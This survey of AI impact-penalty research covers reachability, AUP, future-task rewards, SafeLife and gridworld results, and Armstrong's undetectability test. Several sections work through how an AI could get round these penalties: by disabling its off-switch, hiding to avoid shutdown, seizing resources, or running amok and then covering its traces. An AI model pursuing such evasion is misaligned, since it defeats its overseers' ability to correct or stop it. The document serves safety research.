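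With billions of variables, even the smallest useful plan might have a distance close to 1. A takeover's distance can't exceed 1, so its penalty would then be almost no larger. If the task score also runs from 0 to 1, a penalty weight μ above 1 would stop the agent from doing anything useful, and a lower weight could let it accept both the useful plan and the takeover.

Neither measure accounts for how far apart two cells are. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a test environment of grid worlds with living cells of different colours, uses a measure that does. The measure compares how densely each type of cell occupies each place on average, with and without the agent. The difference is the earth-mover distance, the least amount of moving that would turn one arrangement into the other. Moving an object a short way counts as a small change, and creating one counts as much as bringing it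 from very far away. Two chaotic patterns of similar density count as nearly the same, which deals with the weather problem on a small scale. Distance has an obvious meaning on a grid, but in the real world designers would have to decide how many points on the Shanghai exchange equal a given change in Dhaka's air pressure.

### The importance of knowing *X*

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how much it matters to know whether the AI ran. If the AI has low impact, this should be an unremarkable fact, no more useful for predicting anything people care about than many others. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set ℱ of facts, and define

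*R* = max |*E*(*u*′ | *S*, *X*) − *E*(*u*′ | *S*, ¬*X*)|.

Here *E* is an expected value, *u*′ is any utility function in 𝒰, and *S* is any collection of facts from ℱ. The maximum is over all *u*′ and *S*.

The facts in *S* matter because some effects cancel out on average. Suppose an AI will push the price of steel up if a bridge contract goes ahead and down by the same amount if it doesn't, and both outcomes are equally likely. The expected price is then the same whether or not the AI runs. Once *S* includes the fact that the contract is going ahead, the expected price is higher if the AI runs than if it doesn't.

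However, allowing every collection of facts brings back the election problem. *S* could include the facts that all the other votes are evenly split and that the voter will choose Alice only after eating apricots. Given those facts, *X* decides the election, so the breakfast counts as a large impact. These facts meet the paper's only requirement, which is that they be compatible with both *X* and ¬*X*. Designers would need to exclude such collections, for example by restricting ℱ to facts the AI could plausibly learn.

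The AI, or another superintelligence, could choose utility functions for 𝒰 that probably cover everything people do or might care about. Armstrong and Levinstein would add various others to cover dangers nobody had thought of, and leave out any function that depends directly on *X*. The functions also need a common scale, since multiplying one by 1,000 would multiply its differences by 1,000. If 𝒰 contained every function of the chosen variables with values from 0 to 1, and *S* were empty, *R* would equal the total variation distance. If 𝒰 were smaller and none of its functions gave the lamp any weight, changes to the lamp itself would not count towards *R*.

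In a 2012 post, Armstrong tried to compare *X* with other facts directly, but it is hard to say what makes one fact more important than another. To anyone tracking every particle, the species of a garden plant matters as much as the name of the next US president, because the plant's species affects the positions of atoms in the Sun within eight minutes. He thought it more promising to check whether *X* changes the relative importance of other facts. Without the AI, the president's name matters more than whether some combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligent AI is trying to take over this year, whether such a combination exists presumably matters more.

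*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on penalties that use many auxiliary goals, which are extra scoring functions used only to measure impact. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many of these goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too.

### Comparing whole distributions

Comparing the overall shapes of the two forecasts might let designers avoid choosing variables or utility functions. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the future without a powerful AI to be spread over many possibilities, and a future controlled by one to be much more concentrated. The penalty could compare the means, variances and peaks of the two distributions without matching individual worlds.

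They acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution that looks similar but consists of worlds arranged to suit its goal. The million-cell example is an extreme case. Both distributions are perfectly flat and equally wide, so comparing their shapes shows no difference.

The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = the sum over all worlds *w* of *P*(*w*) × log(*P*(*w*)/*Q*(*w*)).

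Let *P* be the forecast given ¬*X* and *Q* the forecast given *X*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much worse *Q* does than *P*, on average, when *P* is correct. A group of worlds with a probability of 1% under *P* and one in a billion under *Q* adds about 0.16 to the sum, using natural logarithms, and this contribution grows without limit as the probability under *Q* approaches zero. Worlds in which the signal fails have positive probability under *P* but zero probability under *Q*, so the divergence is infinite whatever the AI does, and the penalty can't be used to rank its plans.

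Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that bounded measures from another family, the Bregman divergences, might work, but they leave the question open. The simplest is the sum of the squared differences, which is two in a million in the million-cell example, so it can be as weak as the maximum formula.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also bounded. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses it to measure how much an intervention changes a language model's predictions of the next piece of text. The divergence compares each of two distributions with an even mixture of both and averages the results. The mixture gives every world at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the divergence can't exceed one bit. But two distributions with no world in common always score one bit. Complete worlds given *X* and given ¬*X* never overlap, so every plan would get this maximum.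 Designers would still need to choose variables for coarse graining.

### Does choosing the variables require human values?

Arbital describes the choice of which variables matter as value-laden and complicated. The example of planetary orbits showed that this choice can't be derived from physics, and Naiff and Goel conclude that any useful measure has to specify which changes are relevant to people. If designers must first write down what people care about, a limit on impact loses much of its advantage over a list of harms.

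Experiments in the SafeLife environment show how easily designers' values can enter a measure of side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) scored agents by the earth-mover distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent. Disturbing a green pattern typically added 4 to the score. The score covered only green cells because the designers cared only about those. *SafeLife 1.0* treats it as cheating to build that preference into the training penalty, since the agent is supposed to avoid side effects without learning which colour matters.

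Naiff and Goel answer the objection by saying that rough variables may be enough. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would affect so many things they do care about that it would be a good warning sign. Naiff and Goel ask that a large change in such a stand-in variable always come with a large change in something people value. This condition prevents false alarms, but for safety, designers need at least one of the chosen variables to change whenever something people value changes greatly.

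Armstrong and Levinstein rely on a large and varied set of variables to measure how much the world has changed. To keep its measured impact low, an AI that took over the steel industry would have to leave prices, power use, shipping and billions of other quantities much as they were, and each added variable gives it one more to keep steady. The argument is fairly convincing for harms on that scale, if the formula for *R* can register them. The method offers much less protection against small harms, because a robot could break a vase while billions of variables like the air pressure in Dhaka all stayed the same.

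## Measuring what can still be reached or achieved

Once a robot has broken a vase, nobody can put flowers in it again. Several proposals therefore measure which options an action opens or closes, rather than how much it changes the state of the world.

A robot that moves a chair across a room changes how the room looks but keeps nearly all its options, because it can move the chair back. If it breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any future in which the vase is intact. Counting options also filters out many trivial changes. Almost any movement displaces air, but this rarely stops the robot from doing something later.

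### Getting back to the baseline

The simplest measure of this kind is unreachability, which depends on how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define it as 1 − reach(*s*, *s*′), where *s* is the current state and *s*′ is the baseline state. The reachability of *y* from *x*, reach(*x*, *y*), is the expected value of γᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* under the best policy and γ is a discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.97, and a state the agent can never get to has a reachability of 0.

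This works for the vase, but it fails when the task itself involves something irreversible. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it can never return to a world in which those eggs are whole, so the unreachability of that world rises to its maximum of 1 and stays there. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a robot judged on reversibility would then score no worse if it set the kitchen on fire.

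The box gridworld has the same problem in a less obvious form. If the agent pushes the box to the right, it can push the box back later, but it will then be standing on the other side of the box. The agent can't restore the exact starting state by either route, so both routes get the maximum penalty and it takes the shorter one, which leaves the box stuck in a corner. In the experiments that compared the three baselines, agents with this penalty scored 0 on the box gridworld with every baseline, the same as an agent with no penalty.

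### Relative reachability

Relative reachability covers every state instead of just the baseline state. For a world with *n* possible states, the formula is

*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*n*) × the sum over all states *z* of max(reach(*s*′, *z*) − reach(*s*, *z*), 0).

The measure is the average, over all possible states, of how much less reachable each state is now than it would have been from the baseline. States that the agent can now reach more easily count as zero.

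An agent that pushes the box into the corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is anywhere else. Pushing it to the right makes fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is lower. Agents with this penalty scored close to 1 on the box gridworld with every baseline.

The penalty increases with the amount of damage, but each further loss can add less than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either intact or broken, and ignore the robot's position. The room has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and the robot can reach all of them while every vase is intact. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach half of them, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. If the robot has to break one vase for its task, smashing the other nine would add only 0.499 in total.

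The formula produces this result because it weights every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. They also acknowledged that the exact formula is impractical outside gridworlds, because the agent has to compute how reachable each state is from every other state, and the ten vases alone give about a million pairs.

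### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). For each auxiliary goal, the agent learns Q-values, which estimate how well it could still achieve that goal after taking each action.

Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal per state, where the agent scores a point for reaching that state and the penalty counts only losses. AUP gives designers more freedom. For example, if they set one auxiliary goal for each of the ten vases, each breakage would add the same amount to the total loss.

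Designers may want to correct the agent's goal later, so AUP is meant to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has specified it yet. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the correct one. Turner and colleagues found that AUP often kept the correct goal achievable even when they generated the auxiliary goals at random.

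The impact penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where ∅ is doing nothing and both sums run over the auxiliary goals *i*. In words: for each auxiliary goal, compare how well the agent could do after the action with how well it could do after doing nothing for a step. Ignore whether the difference is a gain or a loss, and add up the differences. Then divide by the total the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing. The agent's score for the action is its task reward minus μ*R*.

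Dividing by the total prevents the choice of units from affecting the result. If the designers scored the auxiliary goals in pence instead of pounds, the differences would grow a hundredfold, but so would the total. This version requires auxiliary rewards that are always positive. If some are not, the designers can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, shelving books and arranging flowers, and could score 10 points on each after doing nothing. If it takes the shortcut and breaks the vase, it can still score 10 for the books but only 4 for the flowers. The differences add up to 6, and dividing by 20 gives a penalty of 0.3. The detour takes a little time, which lowers the book score to 9.5 and leaves the flower score at 10, so the penalty is 0.5/20, or 0.025. If the robot seizes extra resources, it could score 20 on each goal. The differences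 add up to 20, so the penalty is 1.0.

The task reward is 1 for the shortcut and 0.95 for the slower detour. Suppose seizing resources would also earn the full reward of 1.

| Action | Books | Flowers | Penalty | Task reward | Score with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut, breaking the vase | 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Detour | 9.5 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.925 |
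| Seize resources | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot takes the detour. It would prefer the shortcut if there were no penalty, but the detour scores higher once μ exceeds about 0.18. When μ is 1, the robot gains no more by seizing resources than by doing nothing.

If finishing the task ends the episode, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goals afterwards. The Q-values for those goals all fall to zero, and the division makes the penalty exactly 1. With a task reward of 1, finishing is worth 1 − μ. If μ is above 1, this value is negative and the agent never finishes the task.

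### Why gains count as impact

The penalty counts gains in capability as well as losses. If only losses counted in the example, seizing resources would have a penalty of 0 and a score of 1, and the robot would choose it over the detour.

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power is useful for many goals. A varied set of auxiliary goals is a small sample of these, so if an action makes the agent better at achieving nearly all of the auxiliary goals, the agent has probably gained general power. AUP therefore penalises steps towards power without needing a list of the forms power can take. The SafeLife experiments with AUP also appear in the 2022 thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*.

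The formula can penalise gains more than losses. An agent can't lose more than everything it could have achieved, so losses alone never take the penalty above 1. If seizing resources raised the Q-values of both goals in the example from 10 to 200, the penalty would be 19. This difference disappears if the auxiliary goals have a maximum score and the agent can already get close to it, because gaining more power then hardly changes the Q-values.

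Turner and colleagues had a more specific reason for counting gains. Suppose the designers of a factory robot notice a mistake and are about to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it will soon be unable to make progress on any auxiliary goal. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it keeps all its abilities. Hiding is therefore a gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. AUP also gives the robot no reason to switch itself off when nobody else was going to, because that would count as a large loss.

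The shutdown argument works only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, and γ is 0.996. Staying on for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing now still has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible from the next step, when it could still disable the switch. The unscaled penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. An inaction rollout is calculated as if the agent keeps doing nothing and gets shut down, which raises the penalty to about 250.

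Amodei and colleagues considered limiting power more directly by penalising empowerment, which measures how much control an agent's actions give it over the future. Turner and colleagues object that the result depends too much on how the designers encode the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a fall in empowerment, and found that this would miss some side effects. If the agent takes the sushi off the conveyor belt and puts a vase in its place, the vase will break, but the agent may have as much control as before. AUP and relative reachability compare options one by one, so saving the sushi doesn't cancel the loss of the vase.

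Krakovna and colleagues noted that penalising gains can hinder desirable changes more than penalising losses does. A new bridge makes many goals easier to achieve, so AUP can penalise a robot for building a bridge as well as for destroying one.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues instead rewarded the agent for staying able to do other tasks. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place.

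The method treats the current task as the first of two. The other is unknown, and consists of reaching some particular state, with every state equally likely to be the goal. At each step, the agent receives an extra reward,

extra reward = β × *D* × the sum over all tasks *i* of *F*(*i*)*V*ᵢ(*s*).

Here *F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, and *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the expected value of γᴺ for an agent that needs *N* steps to complete it from the current state. *D* is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before then. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and the researchers used the highest value they tried that still let the agent do its current task.

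To stop the agent from interfering with the sushi, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing from the start. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real agent gets its reward only when both have reached the goal. In a world without randomness, if the real agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *n*′, the value of the task is the discount factor γ raised to the larger of the two.

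If γ is 0.9, a task that would take the agent two steps and the reference agent five is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the agent has broken the vase the task requires, it can never complete the task, which is then worth 0. If the task requires sushi that the human would have eaten, the reference agent can never complete it. The task is then worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

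This also explains Krakovna and colleagues' proof that the method creates no incentive to interfere in a world without randomness. The larger of *n* and *n*′ is at least *n*′, so no task is worth more than γ raised to the power *n*′. The agent gets exactly that by doing nothing, so no other behaviour can earn it a higher extra reward. The researchers left extending the proof to random environments for future work.

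Without randomness, the future-task reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Its main contribution is a simple account of why side effects are bad, from which those incentives follow. Like relative reachability, it doesn't penalise gaining power. Once the agent can complete every task as quickly as the reference agent, further power neither raises nor lowers the reward. If seizing a steelworks helped with the current task and closed off no options, the reward would give the agent no reason to hold back.

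The researchers compared the method with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. They used the vase and box gridworlds and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins while boxes stand in its way. An agent with no extra reward caused one side effect per episode in each gridworld, and two and three in the puzzles. The reward for reversibility saved the vase but made no difference in the other three environments. In the puzzles, a coin disappears when collected, so the agent could no longer return to the starting state and lost the reward whatever it did with the boxes.

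The future-task reward, calculated exactly, prevented every side effect in the vase and box gridworlds and in the smaller of two puzzles. The calculation ran out of memory on the larger puzzle, which had only three boxes and three coins. A neural network that estimated the reward could be used in all four environments, but the agent still caused an average of 0.12 side effects with the vase, 0.22 with the box, and 0.53 and 1.04 in the two puzzles.

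### AUP in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds in 2019. In each, the agent could do something its designers would not want:

- push a crate into a corner
- bump into a human who is pacing up and down
- disable its off-switch
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back
- block a pallet on its way to a human

The agent received 1 point for completing its task, and its hidden performance score dropped by 2 points if it caused the side effect. The standard version of AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. Agents learned for 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The researchers changed one part of AUP at a time to see which parts mattered.

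| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP compared with doing nothing from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
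| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

AUP passed all five tests, while relative reachability passed only three. But the relative reachability agent also penalised only losses and compared the world with one in which it had done nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains too. The experiment is therefore better evidence for AUP's baseline, for penalising gains, and for planning ahead than for using auxiliary goals instead of states.

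Krakovna and colleagues found a similar pattern with the off-switch. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, and left it alone if the penalty also counted gains. They add that this did not hold in another gridworld, where interrupting the agent leaves it stuck instead of ending the episode.

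With the starting state as baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless the penalty weight was above 1. The weights may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tried values up to 300 and kept the best.

In the crate gridworld, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner and colleagues argue that if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have needed an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". But the gridworld is tiny. A random goal there assigns a score to every possible position of the crate, so getting the crate stuck reduces how well the agent can achieve nearly any goal. In a much larger world, a random goal might depend almost entirely on details that nobody cares about.

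### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) listed AUP among the methods that needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. A gridworld has dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions. SafeLife's patterns can also grow chaotically, and a single level offers many chances to do damage. Learning how well the agent could do on random goals defined over all those states would take far too much data.

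*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) avoided this problem by using a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. A neural network called an autoencoder then learned to compress each view into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned over a million steps how well the agent could do on this goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task while the penalty weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

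The researchers compared this agent with four others. Two used standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, with no penalty. The third used AUP with a random combination of the picture's pixels in place of the autoencoder's number. The fourth, called Naive, lost points for every cell that differed from its starting state.

In three of the four tasks, the agent earned points for building patterns of grey cells, and in the fourth it had to remove red cells. For each task, the researchers generally made four sets of eight random levels and trained up to five agents of each kind on each set. They measured side effects as disturbance to green cells, which no agent's task reward covered. The table compares AUP with PPO at the end of training.

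| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building, easier levels | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's |
| Building, with more green cells | 63% | Lower than PPO's |
| Building, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same as PPO's |

The Naive agent did less damage than AUP when removing red cells and when building among more green cells, but earned less reward. These levels suit a starting-state baseline because little changes in them unless the agent changes it. When yellow cells appeared at random, the Naive agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

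AUP's advantage comes partly from penalising changes the agent can easily reverse only lightly. The paper proves that if an agent can move between two states in at most *k* steps each way, the best achievable score on any auxiliary goal with rewards from 0 to 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the experiment's γ of 0.97 and three steps each way, this limit is about 2.9, while the maximum possible score is 33.3. An AUP agent can therefore move a crate out of its way with little penalty, while the Naive agent loses points for as long as the crate is out of place.

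SafeLife is a much harder test than the gridworlds, but the results leave much unexplained. Using more than two auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although adding goals had helped in the gridworlds. The version with random pixels cut side effects by 48% in the levels with yellow cells but had little effect in the others. The AUP agent also learned faster than PPO in some tasks, and the researchers suspected that the penalty helped it learn as well as limiting its effects. Raising the final penalty weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further eventually stopped the agent from moving.

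The size of the benefit also varied. In a separate set of runs on the easier building levels, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, compared with 27.8% as many in the main comparison, and kept 98% of PPO's reward. In the main comparison, the researchers tested the agents on the levels they had trained on. In the separate runs, side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels.

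None of the four tasks tested whether the agent would gather power or resist being switched off. The direct evidence that AUP discourages this comes from the off-switch gridworlds.

### Whose options?

Relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward all depend on what the agent itself can still do. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward this way, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) says the same of AUP. The 2026 paper proposes instead to protect whoever is in the agent's care from harm.

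An action can leave the agent's options almost unchanged while removing most of someone else's. If a robot takes away a ladder while someone is on the roof, the robot loses almost nothing because it can put the ladder back in a few steps, but the person loses nearly every option they had. If the agent builds a subagent that can act independently, a measure of the agent's options may also leave out the subagent's abilities.

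In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaced AUP's Q-values with scores from separate overseers and adjusted the penalty weight during use. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) also adapted AUP in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, where they tried to include other people's options. They built a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earned a point for reaching a goal square, lost 0.01 points per step and could smash any vat next to it.

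Like AUP, their side-effect penalty used random auxiliary goals, but it counted only losses. In one level with nobody in it and a vat on the shortest route, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In another level with nobody in it, the share rose only from about 50% to 67%.

When someone was trapped in the vat, an agent with no penalty rescued them 98.7% of the time, simply because the vat was in its way. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's options, which they estimated by applying the agent's own auxiliary Q-values to that person's position. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still left 99.2% of vats intact in the first level, where nobody was trapped.

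Tong and colleagues compared their agent with one without a penalty and with an earlier method based on empathy, but not with AUP. At the same penalty weight, AUP would probably have left the person in the vat too, because it penalises every loss that their method does, and also penalises gains.

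## Leaving no trace that a later observer could find

Relative reachability and AUP both need someone to choose which states or goals count. Armstrong's blog post *Reduced impact AI* (2013) proposed a test that needs no such choice. Under this test, an AI has had a low impact if nobody who examined the future could tell whether it had ever run. Similarly, if people come back in 50 years and can't find any evidence that a man ever existed, he probably had very little effect on the world.

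Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of someone who may have lived in 19th-century London. If all the evidence that survives today cannot settle whether that person lived there, the person's effects have become too faint to distinguish from the noise of the world. This test requires a sensible description of the person. Nobody can tell today whether a serial killer called Jack the Ripper had exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but his murders left plenty of evidence. The switch-on event *X* avoids this problem because the observer only has to decide whether the signal reached the AI.

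Armstrong presents undetectability as sufficient for low impact, but it is not necessary. A robot that only scratched its serial number into a boulder would have little impact, yet an observer could easily tell 50 years later that it had run.

### The ideal observer

A human observer would not be good enough, because a very capable AI might hide its effects from any human investigator or leave no humans alive to investigate. Armstrong therefore makes the observer hypothetical. Before it acts, the AI estimates what a much stronger reasoner would conclude from the state of the world in 50 years' time.

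The design uses two ways of estimating probabilities. The AI actually has *P*′, which is limited by memory and time, while *P* is an idealised version with almost unlimited amounts of both. The AI can't use *P*′ to work out exactly what *P* would give, but it may be able to estimate how well *P* would do, just as a chess player who can't predict a stronger opponent's moves can still predict that she will lose. The AI needs to make a similar prediction of how easily traces of each plan could be found using *P*, and how well the penalty works depends on that prediction.

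*P* examines a slice of the future. Armstrong suggests a slice one metre thick, made up of every point that lies 50 years away by the clock of a freely moving object. Nothing can get from the present to a point 60 years ahead without crossing this slice. *S* is all the information in the slice, meaning the position and velocity of every particle.

The readings in *S* have to be slightly inaccurate. Armstrong assumes classical physics, in which exact readings would let *P* reconstruct the past perfectly, including whether the AI had run. Small errors make minor events from long ago impossible to recover.

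One commenter argued that setting the noise too high or too low could be catastrophic. Too much noise would let the AI take over the world undetected, while too little would let *P* detect the AI whatever it did, so the penalty would no longer track impact. Armstrong replied that the exact level isn't so critical. What an AI did inside a closed room would be very hard to detect 50 years later even with minimal noise. Its expansion across the universe would be easy to detect even with a lot of noise, if only because humans would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. The reply is convincing for these two extremes, but it is less clear that one noise level would hide a paperclip and still reveal an AI that had ruined a single town.

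### The likelihood ratio

As in Armstrong's other designs, the AI is out of public view, and a signal that has a tiny chance of failing switches it on. Its room contains useful tools, and the AI is able to leave. After an hour, the designers thoroughly overwrite its mind and shake the room vigorously.

*P* then compares how probable the data in the slice are if the AI ran with how probable they are if it didn't:

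*P*(*S* | *X*) / *P*(*S* | ¬*X*).

This is a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the data are no evidence either way, and a ratio of 50 means they are 50 times as probable if the AI ran as if it didn't. Both probabilities account for what was known about the world before the signal. Armstrong forbids the AI to reason that it must be running because it is thinking about the question, since that would rule out ¬*X* from the start.

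The AI doesn't know what the slice will contain, so it uses *P*′ to estimate the ratio's expected value. Suppose the only relevant feature of the slice is whether a certain iron mine is empty. The mine has a 0.5 chance of being empty if the AI runs and a 0.01 chance if it doesn't. An empty mine gives a ratio of 0.5/0.01, or 50, and a full one gives 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. Each outcome has a probability of 0.5 if the AI runs, so the expected ratio is about 25.

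| Chance of an empty mine if the AI runs | Chance if it doesn't | Ratio if the mine is empty | Ratio if it is full | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.505 | 25.25 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.999 | 1.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

Armstrong subtracts the expected ratio, multiplied by a penalty weight μ, from a task score between 0 and 1. When the AI averages over futures in which it runs, the expected ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 if the AI leaves no trace. With μ = 0.05, the first plan in the table has a penalty of about 1.26, which exceeds the maximum task score. The second has a penalty of 0.05, almost exactly the penalty for doing nothing.

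An expected ratio close to 1 is a strong guarantee. If it exceeds 1 by ε, the total variation distance between the two forecasts of the slice is at most √ε/2. An expected ratio of 1.0001 limits the distance to 0.005, so running the AI can't have changed the probability of any event that *P* could read from the slice by more than half a percentage point. This includes events that nobody thought to list.

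The ratio depends heavily on how unusual an effect would have been without the AI. In both the first and third rows of the table, the AI changes the mine's chance of being emptied by 49 percentage points. But in the third row it keeps the mine from being emptied, and a full mine would have been unremarkable anyway, so the expected ratio is less than 2. If a war had an even chance of breaking out and the AI made it certain, the expected ratio would also be only 2. Designers could correct for this by raising μ. With μ at 10, making the war certain would lower the AI's score by 10 points compared with doing nothing, while the second plan in the table would lower it by only 0.001.

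### Counting how much data the observer needs

A high penalty weight is useful only if harmless plans keep the expected ratio very close to 1, but many small traces together can push it far above 1. Suppose the slice contains a million independent features, and running the AI raises the chance of each from 0.01 to 0.011. Each feature then has an expected ratio of about 1.0001, and these multiply to roughly 10⁴⁴. Under *P*, the expected number of features present is about 11,000 if the AI ran and about 10,000 if it didn't, so the two cases are easy to distinguish.

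Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an unbounded reasoner with access to the whole slice might always detect the AI, however little it did. They therefore measure how much of the data *P* needs. *P* receives a random sample of the slice, one bit at a time. An AI that has reorganised the world leaves evidence almost everywhere, so a small sample is enough. If *g* is a random sample containing a share ρ of all the data, their measure is

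*R* = the smallest ρ for which *E*′(*P*(*g* | *X*) / *P*(*g* | ¬*X*)) > 10,

where *E*′ is an expected value estimated with *P*′. The choice of 10 is arbitrary. The paper also counts the AI as detected if the inverse ratio has an expected value above 10. In futures where the AI runs, however, the inverse ratio averages at most 1, so this second test matters only if the AI also considers futures in which the signal failed.

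In the example with a million features, *P* needs about 22,800 of them to reach an expected ratio of 10, so *R* is about 0.023. If the AI had instead raised the chance of every feature from 0.01 to 0.5, a single feature would be enough, and *R* would be 0.000001.

The measure therefore rises as the AI's impact falls. Under the formula *U* = *u* − μ*R*, the quiet AI would lose 0.023μ and the conspicuous one almost nothing, so the AI would do best by leaving evidence everywhere. Designers have to reverse the measure before using it as a penalty, which the paper doesn't do. Using 1 − ρ would put the two cases in the right order but barely separate them, with 0.977 for the quiet AI and 0.999999 for the conspicuous one. Using 1/ρ gives about 44 and a million. Designers also need to set a minimum penalty for an AI that *P* can't detect even with the whole slice, because no value of ρ then satisfies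 the formula.

Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, described an earlier version that he had developed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. It compares the AI with a harmless program. Two computers run in similarly shielded rooms. One calculates the digits of *e* for a while, and then someone deletes the program. The other runs an AI with the goal of making paperclips. The AI counts as having low impact if *P* would need as much random data to reach a ratio of 90 to 1 about whether the AI ran as it would about the digits program. Requiring the AI to leave no evidence at all would be too strict, because even calculating digits gives off some radiation.

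Armstrong also pointed out that the AI could cheat by taking over the universe, finding out whether the digits program had run, and spreading that information everywhere along with its paperclips. Evidence about the program would then be as easy to find as evidence about the AI, so the two would count as having the same impact. He suggested counting only evidence about the program that isn't also evidence about the AI, but thought this needed more work.

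### Running wild and then cleaning up

The slice shows the world as it is after 50 years. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* objected that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything to how it would otherwise have been.

Armstrong replied that the AI would have to hide all this from an intelligence greater than its own. It would need to return materials to their places, recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and make new people and societies with false memories of a long past. It also could not overtake the light that had escaped. Light that left Earth in the first year would be at least 48 light years away when the clean-up began. The AI could have surrounded the solar system with mirrors in advance, but would then have to hide them. Armstrong suggested making the data in *S* more precise further from Earth, so that *P* could read the escaped light easily.

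In the post's main example, people want the AI's help in destroying a comet heading for Earth. The commenter suggested that the AI might hide its effects more easily by letting the comet break up into a dense cloud of dust that blocked the view of Earth for 49 years. The AI would then only have to restore Earth. The commenter also worried that readings precise enough for distant stars but noisier near Earth might leave too much room for error about where people were. Armstrong found the dust cloud interesting and said he would consider it further. However, a dust cloud that was unlikely to form without the AI would itself be strong evidence that the AI had run.

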